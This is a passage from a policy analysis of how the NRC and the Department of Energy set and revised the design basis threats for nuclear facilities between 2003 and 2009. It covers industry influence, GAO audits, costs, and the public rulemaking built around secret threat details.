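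The staff also recommended a larger vehicle bomb, a longer list of weapons, an assault by water, and an insider who might take an active part. They limited the weight of equipment and explosives each attacker could carry, reasoning that attackers would rely on speed. They left out infiltration by air because they had found few attacks on fixed sites that used it.

### What the industry objected to

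In January 2003 the staff sent a draft to licensees, other federal agencies, affected states and the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), which represents the industry. The NRC asked the industry what a private guard force could reasonably defend against, how much each defence would cost and how long it would take. While the answers came in, the same staff continued to analyse intelligence and revise the draft.

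Normally the NRC finished its analysis before it asked for comments. In a letter that GAO printed with its report, the NRC said it had deliberately done both at once this time to improve security faster. Only people with clearance could see the draft order, so the companies that would pay for the changes could comment on it, but the public, including the NRC's critics, could not.

NEI objected mainly to the vehicle bomb, several weapons and the violent insider. The staff sent their final recommendations to the commissioners in April.

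| Part of the threat | NEI's objection | Staff's final recommendation | Commissioners' decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of attackers | Not among its main objections | Increase | Accepted |
| Vehicle bomb | Too large | Increase, but only to the size NEI proposed | Accepted |
| Weapons | Some too costly to defend against, or typical of an enemy state | Expand the list, but without several that NEI opposed | Removed two more |
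| Violent insider | No cost-effective defence | Include | Included, with a provision for screening staff |
| Weight each attacker carries | Not among its main objections | Set a limit | Lowered the limit |

NEI argued that terrorists were unlikely to use a bomb as large as the one in the draft and that the authorities would probably detect it. It added that some sites didn't have enough land to put a barrier far enough away. It also warned that one weapon in the draft would make the plants' bullet-resistant shielding obsolete, and that defending against another would cost each site $1 million to $7 million initially and then up to $2 million a year.

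The violent insider was the most expensive item. NEI estimated that each site would spend $2 million to $8 million on equipment and another $5 million a year on extra staff, which came to $325 million a year for staff across all 65 sites. The NRC's staff and commissioners still kept this insider in the DBT, but the commissioners added that a "human reliability program" could make such a person less likely. The program had to include background checks, tests for substance abuse, psychological evaluations and yearly reviews by supervisors.

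### How the commissioners voted

One of the commission's five seats was empty, so a change to the DBT needed three of four votes. The commissioners accepted most of the staff's recommendations, but one supported the larger bomb size from the earlier draft and suggested exempting sites that did not have enough land.

Strong evidence supported including the two weapons that the commissioners removed. The staff had reported that one was readily available and appeared in captured terrorist training videos. The other had not been used in the United States but had been found in weapons caches there. NEI had opposed at least one of the two, a weapon the staff described as a staple of terrorist arsenals since the 1970s.

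The memorandum recording the decision contains no reason for removing the two weapons. In the written votes, one commissioner called them weapons of an enemy of the United States. Another agreed that terrorists were increasingly likely to use them but first wanted to know whether private guards could reasonably defend against them. A third voted to keep them and told GAO that defending against one of them was affordable.

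### Threat or feasibility

GAO concluded that the consultation "created the appearance" that the NRC had fitted the threat to what the industry considered feasible. NRC officials replied that the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of whether the defences were reasonable. Danielle Brian of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called GAO's findings "shocking" and said that the NRC allowed the industry to lobby its security staff for lower standards (*Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*).

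GAO had good grounds for its suspicion. The staff reduced the bomb to the size that NEI had proposed, and it dropped several weapons after meeting with the industry. GAO found that the intelligence had not changed in the meantime. But the staff kept the violent insider, despite the cost, and a weapon that NEI opposed. NRC and Department of Energy officials told GAO that most terrorist vehicle bombs had been smaller than the one in the final DBT. Intelligence and law enforcement officials had no information that contradicted the NRC's reading of the threat, although they stressed how uncertain it was.

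The NRC's explanation is possible, since analysts can look at the same data again and change their minds, but it is incomplete. The staff justified the smaller bomb partly by saying that the larger one would not be "reasonable or practical" to include, which concerns plants rather than terrorists. They dropped some weapons because terrorists had rarely used them, yet they recommended some of the same weapons for the DBT that covers weapons-usable nuclear material, so rarity can't be the whole reason for the difference. The NRC had a sensible argument for assuming a stronger attacker at those sites, because a theft could do far more harm than sabotage and thieves would need greater capabilities. But how to weigh that harm is a policy question that intelligence about terrorists can't settle.

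The industry argued that private guards should not have to defend against the larger bomb and the disputed weapons, because these were typical of an enemy of the United States, against whom the 1967 regulation requires no defence. This argument was weak when applied to a weapon that terrorists had used for decades. The staff's screening had already removed items that a foreign military would be more likely to use, and the NRC did not rely on the 1967 regulation to excuse plants from defending against al Qaeda. NEI's own figures weaken the argument further, because if a site can defend against a weapon for a few million dollars, private guards can defend against it, and the dispute is about who should pay.

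The shortage of land was NEI's best point, because no licensee can build a barrier on ground it doesn't own. But only some sites had this problem, and the commissioner who suggested exemptions would have applied them to those sites. The choice of legal path may have made exemptions harder to accept. If every plant must meet the standard of adequate protection, a regulator has a reason to set that standard low enough for the most cramped site to meet.

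Despite the 1987 court ruling on adequate protection, the NRC asked the industry for cost estimates, which its staff summarised for the commissioners. When the commissioners removed the two weapons, they also ordered a study of what it would cost to defend against one of them. The NRC told GAO that it routinely analyses costs and benefits when it writes regulations and guidance. This does not prove that cost decided the outcome, but one commissioner openly gave affordability as a reason to include a weapon, and the same reasoning could keep another weapon out. That is hard to reconcile with the NRC's denial in 2007 that "reasonably" meant "affordably".

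### A standard without criteria

In a press release on the day of the order, the NRC (2003) called the new DBT the "largest reasonable threat" that a private guard force "should be expected to defend" against "under existing law". The legal limits are fairly clear. For example, the commissioners agreed that a plant did not have to "defeat" an attack if that required offensive tactics that private guards cannot legally use. But the guards had to stop the attackers from destroying or disabling vital equipment. Congress can change the legal limits, and in August 2005 it allowed the NRC to authorise machine guns for some guard forces, once the Attorney General had approved guidelines.

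"Reasonable" is much harder to define. The audit agency GAO told Congress in *Nuclear Power* (2006) that individual commissioners had used "differing criteria", such as the cost or practicality of a defence. The commissioners also had no agreed definition of an enemy of the United States. They had asked the NRC's lawyers for a paper on the subject for their approval, but the lawyers produced only an analysis, which the commissioners did not vote on.

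GAO thought it proper for the commissioners to consider what private guards can do, but it objected to mixing this judgment with the threat assessment and to the lack of any stated basis for it. If the staff first report what terrorists can do, and the commissioners then decide which of those attackers a plant must defend against, anyone with access can see what the commissioners left out and ask who will deal with it. But if the staff have already removed inconvenient items from the assessment, the commissioners may not know there is anything to discuss.

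GAO therefore recommended that an office other than the threat staff collect industry comments. It also asked the commissioners to make force-on-force exercises more realistic and to adopt explicit criteria stating which factors they would consider and how they would weigh them. In a June 2006 letter to Congress, the NRC (2006) said it had already assigned other branches to collect comments, and it agreed to keep improving the exercises. It rejected the criteria, arguing that they could "unduly" restrict the commissioners' judgment and that the agency had long experience of revising the DBT.

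GAO had already answered this objection in its report. It wanted general criteria to guide the commissioners, not detailed rules to bind them, and it thought the criteria would be especially useful because the decisions are secret. This seems right, since outsiders can't see which weapons the commissioners excluded, and a published account of how they decide would be almost the only check available to the public.

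GAO later marked all three recommendations as "Closed - Implemented" on its website, which is generous for the one on criteria. For that recommendation, GAO cited the NRC's 2007 rule, which explained that the 1967 regulation was aimed at attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out. This helps to define an enemy of the United States, but it does not explain how the commissioners decide what is reasonable for a private guard force, which was the other half of the recommendation. GAO's note does not mention any factors or weights.

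### What plants built and hired

GAO visited four sites, one in each NRC region, to see what the licensees had changed. These four cannot represent all 65 sites, but the NRC told GAO that the others had made similar changes.

All four plants had installed more cameras and begun random patrols of their outer land. Inside, they had added fences and other obstacles to slow attackers, and built bullet-resistant positions from which guards could fire. Each had raised the minimum number of guards on duty and given them more training. At three of the four, the number on any shift was above the NRC's minimum for guards assigned to respond to an attack. GAO gave no total for guards hired across the industry.

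To defend against the larger bomb, licensees built a second ring of vehicle barriers farther out and kept the old one. Most used rows of large steel-reinforced concrete blocks, and one used boulders weighing up to seven tons. Guards searched vehicles at the outer ring and again at the inner one, while colleagues watched from protected positions.

The sites used these measures differently. Two aimed to stop attackers outside the most important buildings, and one of them, which had plenty of open land, added a second system of intrusion sensors that the NRC did not require. The other two combined outside defences with guards posted indoors where attackers would have to pass. One of these relied more on its indoor guards, partly because some outdoor positions would have exposed them to more radiation. The performance-based approach is meant to allow this variety.

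Eleven sites needed more time than the October 2004 deadline allowed. A common reason was a shortage of bullet-resistant steel, which was in heavy demand for the war in Iraq. One site also had trouble getting cement. All licensees had received the same order on the same day, so they were looking for the same materials at once.

### What it cost

The published totals for security spending all come from the industry, and the orders contain no estimate. Wells cited NEI's estimate that companies would have invested about $1 billion in security between September 2001 and the end of 2004. GAO's 2006 report gives a higher NEI figure of more than $1.2 billion, from a survey of plants current as of June 2004.

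The higher figure is about $18 million per site, roughly five times the most the NRC had expected any site to pay for vehicle barriers in 1994, without adjusting for inflation. It covers all security improvements since the attacks, including the interim measures, so it does not measure the cost of the new DBT alone. NEI also had an interest in showing that the industry had already spent a lot.

GAO watched a force-on-force exercise at an unnamed site and called the site's ability to defend against the new DBT "at best questionable". The licensee told GAO that it spent another $37 million on security over the next six months, about twice the industry's average for the whole period. In a second exercise, the NRC found the site's defence adequate. An average based on what licensees had built by mid-2004 leaves out what some would have to add after exercises tested their defences.

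### Approved on paper

Both sides agreed that plants had become more secure. Wells said there was "no doubt" about it, and Nuclear Notes' *Breaking News* (2006) records the industry's similar testimony to Congress. But the October 2004 approvals did not settle whether each plant could stop the new attackers.

The NRC first expected its review of the new plans to take two years but finished in six months, using 20 of its own staff and 20 people from a national laboratory. The industry had written a template that was supposed to supply about 80 percent of each plan. GAO read 12 of the plans and found little in them except the template. The plans did not show where guards would be stationed or how long they would take to reach their positions, which a reviewer needs to know to estimate the chance of interrupting an attack. GAO's security specialists called the plans "at best, general guidelines".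 The NRC planned to visit only six or seven sites to check the plans against the buildings.

NRC officials said that the plans were mainly meant to commit licensees to the regulations, and that inspections and force-on-force exercises would show whether the defences worked. But the NRC had stopped its regular force-on-force exercises after September 2001, partly because it thought them unsafe while guards were on high alert. It ran 15 pilot exercises in 2003, only some of which used the full DBT. Regular exercises using the new DBT began in November 2004.

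These tests were better than those of the 1990s. The NRC planned to visit each site every three years instead of every eight, and both sides used laser equipment to record hits. But the NRC let NEI choose the company that supplied the mock attackers, and that company also provided the guards at about half of the sites. In 2004 Wells questioned whether a team from such a company would be independent.

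By 30 March 2006 the NRC had tested 27 of the 65 sites, and it expected to finish the first round in 2007. At the other 38, it had approved plans and carried out routine inspections but had not yet tested the guards against the new assumed attackers.

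## How the Department of Energy revised its own threat, 2003 to 2008

The Department of Energy (DOE) also had to choose a new assumed attacker after September 11, but for sites that hold nuclear weapons, plutonium and highly enriched uranium. DOE owns these sites, hires contractors to run and guard them, and writes the DBT that the guards must defeat. It also pays for the defence with money it requests from Congress, whereas the NRC heard about costs from the companies that would have to pay them. In *Nuclear Security*, GAO testimony to a House subcommittee, Nazzaro (2004) put the 2004 security budget at nearly $900 million for the two main offices responsible and $118 million for the others.

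DOE and the NRC both helped write the Postulated Threat, a secret intelligence estimate of the terrorists who might attack American nuclear weapons facilities. The NRC held that the estimate did not apply to commercial sites. DOE traditionally based its DBT on it, and its 1999 DBT assumed the same number of attackers as the 1998 estimate.

### Why the new DBT took 21 months

DOE officials realised right after the September 11 attacks that the 1999 DBT was obsolete, but the deputy secretary did not sign a new one until May 2003. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2004) attributed the delay partly to the intelligence agencies, which had planned to finish a new Postulated Threat by April 2002 but did not release it until January 2003. The agencies had other urgent work, and the participants argued about how capable future terrorists would be and what it would cost to stop them. DOE and the Defense Department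 started on a joint interim policy in December 2001 but dropped it because neither wanted to act before the Postulated Threat was ready.

DOE meanwhile wrote four drafts of its own, and only the last, in April 2003, took account of the finished estimate. The drafts went through the department's normal policy process, which aims for consensus and typically allows 60 days for comments and 60 more for settling disagreements. Contractors could also comment. Officials at all levels told GAO that concern about resources played a large role, and some called the result the "funding basis threat", meaning the largest threat the department could afford to defend against.

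The head of policy in DOE's security office blamed the delay on the late Postulated Threat and the slow process. The dates partly support this, since the final DBT came only four months after the Postulated Threat. GAO put more weight on the search for consensus, because DOE had been working on the DBT for most of the 21 months. Later events favour GAO's view. GAO recorded that the deputy secretary began issuing DBTs directly, outside the normal process, and the next one appeared about five months after the 2004 report. But that revision did not have to wait for a new Postulated Threat, so the change in process may not fully explain its speed.

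During the 21 months, DOE officially required its sites to defeat only the attackers described in its 1999 design basis threat. As at the power plants, temporary measures partly made up for this. Within hours of the September 11 attacks, the sites went to a higher alert level, which added nearly 30 measures, such as more guards and vehicle searches. This cost each site between $18,000 and nearly $200,000 a week, mostly in overtime. DOE's inspector general found that the overtime left guards tired and reduced their training. Most sites had not tested whether the measures would work against a larger force.

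### A threat below the intelligence estimate

The 1999 DBT assumed the same attacking force at every site that held the most sensitive category of weapons-usable material. The 2003 DBT assumed more attackers at every site but split the sites into levels, an approach DOE called a graded threat. Sites that handled complete weapons had to defeat a force near the bottom of the range in the Postulated Threat. The other sites had to defeat a significantly smaller force, about the size DOE had assumed in the early 1980s.

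DOE's security officials gave GAO three reasons for going below the estimate:

- They believed that the Postulated Threat covered only complete weapons and test devices. GAO read the document and found that it covered nuclear material as well.
- They thought that its higher figures described the worst case anywhere in the world over ten years, while the DBT looked five years ahead, at sites in a country where terrorists would find it harder to operate. The 1998 estimate had separated threats abroad from threats at home, but the 2003 estimate no longer did.
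- They called the estimate a reference guide that they did not have to follow rigidly. The estimate itself agrees that policy officials should make the final decisions about risk.

The last reason is sound, but it shows only that DOE was free to choose a different number. The second is a real disagreement about the threat, and DOE's experts may have been right. Even so, DOE was overruling the intelligence agencies on the very point they had reconsidered after September 11.

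The levels also rested on a doubtful view of the consequences of an attack. Terrorists who reached certain materials might be able to build and detonate a crude nuclear device on the spot. DOE's independent oversight office argued, and GAO agreed, that a site where this was possible should be protected against the same assumed force as a site with finished weapons, since the worst outcome at both was a nuclear explosion.

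The 2003 DBT also covered sabotage that would spread radioactive, chemical or biological material. In it, DOE told sites to meet "industry standards" for chemicals, but GAO had reported two months earlier that no such standards existed. DOE counted aircraft as a threat but left stopping them to other federal agencies. It expected sites only to limit the damage, for example by how they stored material.

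### Deadlines and money

DOE made the new DBT effective immediately but said sites would carry out much of it in fiscal years 2005 and 2006. Many sites took this to mean that inspectors would judge them against the attackers described in the 1999 DBT until the end of September 2006. In September 2003 the deputy secretary clarified that new and restarted operations had to comply at once. DOE did not issue the list of the attackers' weapons and abilities until February 2004, nine months after the DBT, so sites had to start planning without it.

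Most sites estimated that they would need two to five years to meet the new DBT, if they received funding. The 2003 and 2004 budgets had included nothing for it. GAO concluded that the 2006 deadline was probably unrealistic for some sites. It also concluded that sites unable to counter the new threat "should be considered to be at higher risk" than under the old one, an increase due only to DOE's revised assumptions about attackers.

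GAO made seven recommendations, including reexamining the graded threat and reporting regularly to Congress on which sites were at high risk. Glenn Podonsky, DOE's security director, replied with a one-page letter that did not address them individually. He wrote that DOE was committed to an "accurate and comprehensive" DBT and would consider the recommendations as part of its management priorities for 2004. When the report came out in April, Podonsky told Congress he thought the reasoning behind the DBT was sound, but he ordered a review of how DOE developed it.

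A year later, upgrades were still behind schedule at the weapons sites run by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency within DOE. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *The National Nuclear Security Administration's Implementation of the 2003 Design Basis Threat* (2005), the sites had estimated that they needed $203 million for upgrades in 2004 and 2005 but received $141 million. NNSA halved its target for 2005, which left about 87 percent of the upgrades for the final year.

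The short deadline also led some sites to spend mostly on guards, because a site can hire guards sooner than it can design a building or prove that a new sensor works. At three of the five sites that the auditors visited, guards and their equipment accounted for 68 to 92 percent of the planned cost. One site that had started planning before 2003 expected technology to halve the number of new guards it needed, saving about $15 million a year. NNSA later reported that it had met the goals of the 2003 DBT at its most sensitive sites, but by then DOE had replaced that DBT.

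### Up in 2004, down in 2005

In October 2004 DOE issued a much more demanding DBT and gave sites until October 2008 to meet it. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2005) attributes the change to GAO's own recommendations, criticism in Congress and a new review of intelligence. The exact number of attackers in the DBT is secret, but the Project On Government Oversight's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex* reports that guards would have to repel more than three times as many attackers as before September 11, with deadlier weapons and larger truck bombs.

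GAO interviewed 105 guards at five sites run by DOE's energy, science and clean-up offices. They were about a tenth of the guards there, too few to represent the rest. Sixty-five rated their force's readiness as high, but 74 were not at all confident that they could defeat the attackers in the 2004 DBT. Security officials at the five sites preliminarily estimated that meeting the 2004 DBT would cost another $384 million to $584 million.

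DOE replaced the 2004 DBT after fourteen months. The replacement, *Design Basis Threat Policy (U)* (2005), is secret apart from its cover page, which is dated 29 November. Citing POGO, George Lobsenz of the trade newsletter The Energy Daily wrote in 2008 that the new version cut the assumed attacking force by 25 percent. The cut applied everywhere except the Pantex plant in Texas, which assembles warheads, and the office that transports weapons and material. DOE had concluded that the 2004 DBT would cost too much, according to POGO's *Transforming US Strategic Posture and Weapons Complex*, and some people called its replacement the "dollar-based threat".

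Podonsky told a House subcommittee in March 2008 that DOE was taking "another hard look" at the 2005 DBT, which he said relied on "rather dated" intelligence. He said the threat had changed and DOE had to decide whether some sites still needed the expensive upgrades. On 12 August, DOE's *Graded Security Protection (GSP) Policy* (2008) cancelled the DBT. POGO's *In the Midst of Nuclear Weapons Site Security Test Failures* (2008) reported that requirements would vary more between sites and fall at some, but those for Pantex and the transport office would stay at about the 2004 level.

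| Date | Assumed attacking force | Deadline for sites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2003 | Larger than in 1999, but below the intelligence estimate at most sites | End of September 2006 |
| October 2004 | Much larger | October 2008 |
| November 2005 | Reportedly 25 percent smaller at most sites | 2008 |
| August 2008 | Reportedly smaller at some sites | Not public |

The assumed threat probably fell at most sites in 2005 and at some in 2008, though the evidence comes from POGO and unnamed officials. Lobsenz's sources said that the 2008 policy partly reflected new intelligence about particular sites, while POGO thought that DOE mainly wanted to save money. Podonsky's testimony is consistent with both explanations. Old intelligence is a good reason to repeat a threat assessment, but it does not show that the new estimate will be lower, and DOE had a strong financial reason to hope that it would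 be.

DOE brought back the name "design basis threat" in *DOE O 470.3C, Design Basis Threat (DBT) Order* (2016). A 2020 amendment incorporated the latest intelligence and added a drone scenario, according to the DOE Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security.

### Moving the material

Assuming a larger attacking force raises costs at every site that must be able to defeat it. Each site needs its own sensors, barriers and guards on every shift, even if it stores little material. An owner can therefore spend less by storing the material in fewer places. It can also change the material. DOE planned to dilute most of its uranium-233, a weapons-usable form of uranium, until it no longer needed the highest level of protection. A power company doesn't have these options, because it needs the fuel in its reactors to generate electricity.

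In 2007 DOE kept its most sensitive material at ten sites and proposed to reduce them to five. The largest early saving was at Hanford, a former plutonium production site in Washington state. Hanford had planned to send most of its material to the Savannah River Site in South Carolina by the end of September 2006. In February 2005 DOE postponed the move, partly because Savannah River could not store some of the plutonium in its existing form. GAO reported that Hanford would have to spend about $85 million more a year to protect the material against the 2004 DBT.

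The law also barred the shipments until DOE gave Congress a plan for disposing of the plutonium, which DOE did not do until September 2007. GAO's *Securing U.S. Nuclear Material* (2007) reports that upgrading security at Hanford and keeping the plutonium there through 2018 would cost $831 million. Securely transporting surplus plutonium from Hanford and two laboratories to Savannah River would cost about $116 million. DOE scheduled the first shipments for October 2007.

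The saving is smaller than these two figures suggest, because DOE also planned a plant at Savannah River to seal the plutonium in glass. The plant would cost $300 million to $500 million to build and $75 million a year to run. But that money would pay for permanent disposal, which guarding the plutonium at Hanford would not achieve. Savannah River also had its own plutonium and needed strong defences anyway.

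Some sites moved their material faster. Rocky Flats, a former weapons plant in Colorado, had shipped out its remaining material by April 2004, and a laboratory in Idaho cleared its only known storage facility for such material in May 2005. Work across the whole complex was slower, and a committee that DOE set up in 2005 had drafted only two of its eight plans by October 2007. DOE complained that GAO gave it too little credit for its progress.

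POGO also wanted the material moved, but faster, and objected to lower requirements in the meantime. According to Lobsenz, DOE exempted one laboratory from the 2005 DBT because it planned to remove the material by 2012. Spending heavily on a site that will soon be empty makes little sense, but the material still needs protection until it is moved, and at Hanford the removal date had already slipped.

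### How far the budget sets the attacker

GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2007) still describes the January 2003 Postulated Threat, the intelligence agencies' formal estimate, as the most recent. DOE therefore issued DBTs in 2003, 2004 and 2005 with three different assumed forces while that estimate stayed the same. Other intelligence may account for some of the rise in 2004, but cost is the only reported reason for the reduction in 2005.

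A DOE study of its earlier DBTs found that, even before September 11, political and budgetary pressure and an apparent wish for fewer guards had played a significant role in setting the number of attackers. Government Executive's *Departing DOE chief describes improvements to nuclear weapons complex* (2005) quotes then energy secretary Spencer Abraham as saying that the DBT in force before the attacks was the lowest ever, partly because a lower threat was cheaper to meet. Yet the 1999 DBT had matched the intelligence estimate exactly. Both accounts can be true if budget concerns also influenced the estimate, and GAO found that the agencies writing the 2003 estimate did argue about resources.

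Intelligence still influenced the DBT. The attacks of 2001 led both DOE and the NRC to assume a larger attacking force, and neither later returned to its old number. But intelligence gave a wide range of possible force sizes, and DOE's budget helped determine where in that range, or how far below it, its DBT fell. The limits of private guards played a similar role at the NRC.

GAO found in 2007 that DOE and the NRC had set different DBTs for similar weapons-grade material, and urged them to adopt a common one. Both refused, and the NRC argued that protection should fit the type, form, purpose and quantity of the material at each site. That argument could justify different rules for different materials, but it doesn't justify rules that depend on who owns the material.

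Kirkham and Kuperman (2013), in *Protecting U.S. Nuclear Facilities from Terrorist Attack*, propose one DBT for every facility where an attack could be catastrophic, with the government providing whatever protection a private company cannot. They accept that resources are limited but object to assuming a weaker attacker for that reason. Their approach would at least make a shortfall easier to see. When DOE kept a threat but missed the deadline for meeting it, it had to tell Congress, and in June 2006 it sent a report showing which sites were late and how much their risk would fall each year. After DOE lowered the threat, some of those sites could comply without improving their defences.

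## The public rule, the secret details and the dispute over aircraft, 2005 to 2009

The secret 2003 orders had left the published DBT in 10 CFR 73.1 out of date. The NRC had to rewrite it in public without revealing how many attackers it assumed, what weapons they carried or how large their bombs were.

### From secret orders to a public rule

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a local group in California, had sued the NRC, arguing that it had unlawfully revised the DBT without the public procedure that a rule requires. The case became moot when the NRC agreed to make a rule. The NRC announced the planned amendment in June 2004, according to *Public Citizen v. NRC* (Hall, 2009), the court opinion that decided a later lawsuit by the same groups.

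In July 2004 the Committee to Bridge the Gap filed a new petition. It asked for a DBT that covered the abilities shown on September 11, plus a margin of safety, for plans and exercises to match, and for steel shields to protect plants from aircraft. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received 845 comments on the petition, 528 of them form letters. Most supported the petition, asked for a stronger DBT or urged the NRC to consider the request. Industry commenters all opposed it because they considered the 2003 orders sufficient.

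In a mid-2005 draft, the NRC's staff reasoned that the new rule would only repeat the orders and impose nothing new, so the backfit rule did not apply. Chairman Nils Diaz's marked-up copy, printed in the NRC's *Proposed Rulemaking to Revise 10 CFR 73.1, Design Basis Threat (DBT) Requirements* (2005), replaces that reasoning with a finding that the rule redefined adequate protection. Existing plants noticed little difference, because the NRC had already approved their plans. But unlike the orders, which bound only named licensees, the regulation would also bind any company that built a plant later. The NRC also publicly explained why it did not have to weigh the cost, an explanation it had not given in 2003.

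Section 651 of the Energy Policy Act, signed on 8 August 2005, required the NRC to revise the DBT by rulemaking and to consider twelve factors. All five commissioners approved the proposed rule in October. The NRC published it on 7 November 2005 and the final rule on 19 March 2007.

### The twelve factors

| Factor listed by Congress | What the NRC did in the 2007 rule |
| --- | --- |
| The events of September 11 | Treated them as central to the whole revision |
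| Physical, cyber, biochemical and other threats | Added cyber attack; kept incapacitating agents |
| Several coordinated teams with many people | Added multiple groups; kept the number secret |
| Help from several employees | Removed the wording that referred to one individual |
| Suicide attacks | Added attackers "willing to kill or be killed" |
| Threats by water and air | Added water; left out air |
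| Large explosives and modern weapons | Widened the wording; kept sizes and types secret |
| Attackers with sophisticated knowledge of the plant | Added enough knowledge to find critical equipment |
| Long-lasting fires | Left them out as a result of an attack; dealt with them in separate orders |
| Attacks on shipments of spent fuel | Left them to a separate order and a planned rule |
| Emergency planning around plants | Left it to other programmes |
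| Theft of nuclear material | Kept a separate DBT for theft |

Several commenters accused the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) of breaking the law by leaving some factors out of its proposal. The NRC replied that Congress had told it to "consider" the factors, not to adopt them. The court later agreed, and Hall wrote that Congress could not have meant "a sort of shopping list". This reading is fair, but it means that section 651 gave the public less than it might seem to, because the NRC had to explain its position on each factor but could reject any of them.

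Its answer on the first factor shows how much the size of an attacking group can depend on how attacks are counted. Some commenters wanted plants to be ready for 19 attackers, the number of hijackers on September 11. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission disagreed and pointed out that the government's terrorism report for 2001 described four separate but coordinated hijackings, while the FBI counted a single act by four teams. The same hijackers can therefore be recorded as one group of 19 or as four groups averaging fewer than five people.

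The NRC said it had weighed both views in a statistical study of hundreds of terrorist attacks, including the few very large ones. It compared the study with attacks on protected sites and with terrorists' training manuals. The agency did not say how it finally counted September 11. It could probably have explained that choice without revealing the number of attackers, since one event among hundreds would not show the result.

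### The old text and the new

The table compares the wording for radiological sabotage.

| Feature | Before 2007 | From 2007 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacking force | "Several persons" | A force able to attack as one group, as several groups, as groups with individuals, or as separate individuals |
| Commitment and knowledge | Well trained and dedicated | Also willing to kill or be killed, and able to identify critical equipment |
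| Inside help for attackers | May include "a knowledgeable individual" | Knowledgeable help, with no number given |
| Internal threat | An insider, including an employee in any position | "An internal threat" |
| Transport | A four-wheel-drive land vehicle | Land and water vehicles |
| Bomb on land | A four-wheel-drive vehicle bomb | Any land vehicle bomb, possibly coordinated with an assault |
| Bomb on water | None | A waterborne vehicle bomb, possibly coordinated with an assault |
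| Cyber attack | None | "A cyber attack" |

In 1994 the NRC had told licensees that they did not have to defeat a vehicle bomb and an assault at the same time, but the new text allows for both at once. The wording on suicide attackers changed less in practice, because the NRC said it had assumed that level of commitment since its first DBTs. The shorter wording on insiders lets the NRC raise their number in the secret documents without amending the regulation.

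Public comments helped change the text in two places. The first was the description of the attacking force. In the 2005 proposal, the NRC wrote that attackers could operate "as one or more teams". Commenters warned that a licensee could read "one or more" as a choice and prepare for a single team. They cited a licensing board decision from earlier that year, which had found this kind of wording ambiguous. The NRC did not accept that the phrase was ambiguous, but it rewrote the passage to require a defence against "each of the following modes". A licensee's plan must now be able to defeat both one large group and several small ones.

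The second was cyber attack, which the NRC had not mentioned in the proposed text. One commenter asked for a thorough assessment of the threat to plant computers, and Congress had listed cyber attack among the factors. The NRC added it to both DBTs, arguing that this put no new burden on licensees because orders had required them to address cyber weaknesses since February 2002. A separate rule in 2009 set out the detailed duties.

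In both places, the commenters could see the words they were criticising, or could see that something was missing.

### Commenting on a threat without its numbers

The staff considered three ways of making a rule about secret matters, which they described in the analysis attached to the 2005 proposal:

1. Create a new procedure for secret rules. The regulation could then have contained every detail, but the NRC would have given the public neither notice nor a chance to comment.
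2. Remove all detail from the regulation and refer readers to secret documents.
3. Publish a general description, about as detailed as the old one, and keep the specifics in separate documents that the regulation does not mention.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission chose the third option, which resembled its approach in the previous revision. The staff chose to publish details that attackers "would likely" assume anyway and that would not help them plan.

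Details of specific weapons, ammunition, vehicles, bomb sizes and the size of the force fail that test, and the NRC kept them in the adversary characteristics documents. It also wrote a guide to each DBT. The sabotage guide contains safeguards information, and the theft guide is classified. An interest in the result, such as a plant's neighbour has, does not count as a need to know what the guides contain.

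In the proposal, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission argued that publishing the numbers "could substantially assist an adversary in planning an attack". Attackers who knew what a plant had prepared for would know what they had to exceed. The agency acknowledged that the public had "a vital stake" in the plants' security and a right to meaningful comment, and said it had balanced these interests against the need for secrecy.

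The critics objected to the procedure as much as to the secrecy. They argued that only a few parties had seen the documents containing the rule's technical basis, so nobody else could comment on it intelligently. According to the NRC's summary of the comments, some said the agency was "simply codifying secret orders to avoid public scrutiny". They added that the NRC could later change the specifics without telling anyone, because they were not in the rule. They asked the NRC to disclose at least the general legal and technical principles it had discussed with the industry.

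The Nuclear Regulatory Commission answered that the published text contained everything a licensee legally had to obey. It described the secret documents as guidance, which agencies may write without public comment and which is "not legally enforceable". It added that people could comment on the number of attackers or the size of bombs without seeing the secret figures, and that many had done so.

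The first part of this answer holds up better in law than in practice, because plants still have to defeat mock attackers who match the secret figures. The staff had also written in the 2005 analysis that the secret documents would "include requirements consistent with those in the DBT orders". The second part is true, but when critics proposed a number, the NRC could not tell them whether its own was higher or lower. It also declined to publish a detailed comparison between the 2004 petition and the DBT already in force, because the comparison might have compromised security.

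Before 2001, critics could challenge the figure of three attackers because it had become public, and the NRC had to defend it. The new figure was secret, so people without security clearance could not challenge it.

### Who saw the documents

The NRC shared drafts of the secret documents with licensees and the Nuclear Energy Institute while the public comment period was open. It also shared them with New Jersey and Illinois, which had obtained clearance and shown a need to know. It then extended the comment period by 30 days at the institute's request.

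Some commenters suspected that the industry was shaping the rule in private. The agency replied in the final rule that it had shared the drafts only to help licensees plan their defences, and had neither received nor considered non-public comments on the rule.

The draft of this reply that the commissioners reviewed, in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Final Rulemaking to Revise 10 CFR 73.1, Design Basis Threat (DBT) Requirements* (2007), was more candid. In it, the NRC acknowledged that it had also shared the documents "to get specific comments" on them, and that extending the deadline at the same time had "admittedly caused some confusion". The published reply contains neither statement. The two versions do not strictly contradict each other, because the NRC distinguished between comments on the rule and comments on the guidance. But it invited the industry, and not citizen groups,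 to comment on the guidance, which contained the numbers.

The industry wanted the NRC to make the secret documents formally part of the regulation, so that the agency could not change them without consulting licensees. The NRC refused, partly because this might have exposed the documents to public disclosure, but it agreed that each future change caused by a new threat would need a documented evaluation. Campaigners also objected to the NRC's freedom to change the assumed threat quietly, but they feared that the agency would lower it, while companies feared that it would raise it.

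### What oversight remained

The five commissioners were the main check because they could read everything. Their written votes on the rule are public. Four approved it, and the fifth, Gregory Jaczko, approved it in part and disapproved in part. Several of his objections concerned how the NRC decided on the threat.

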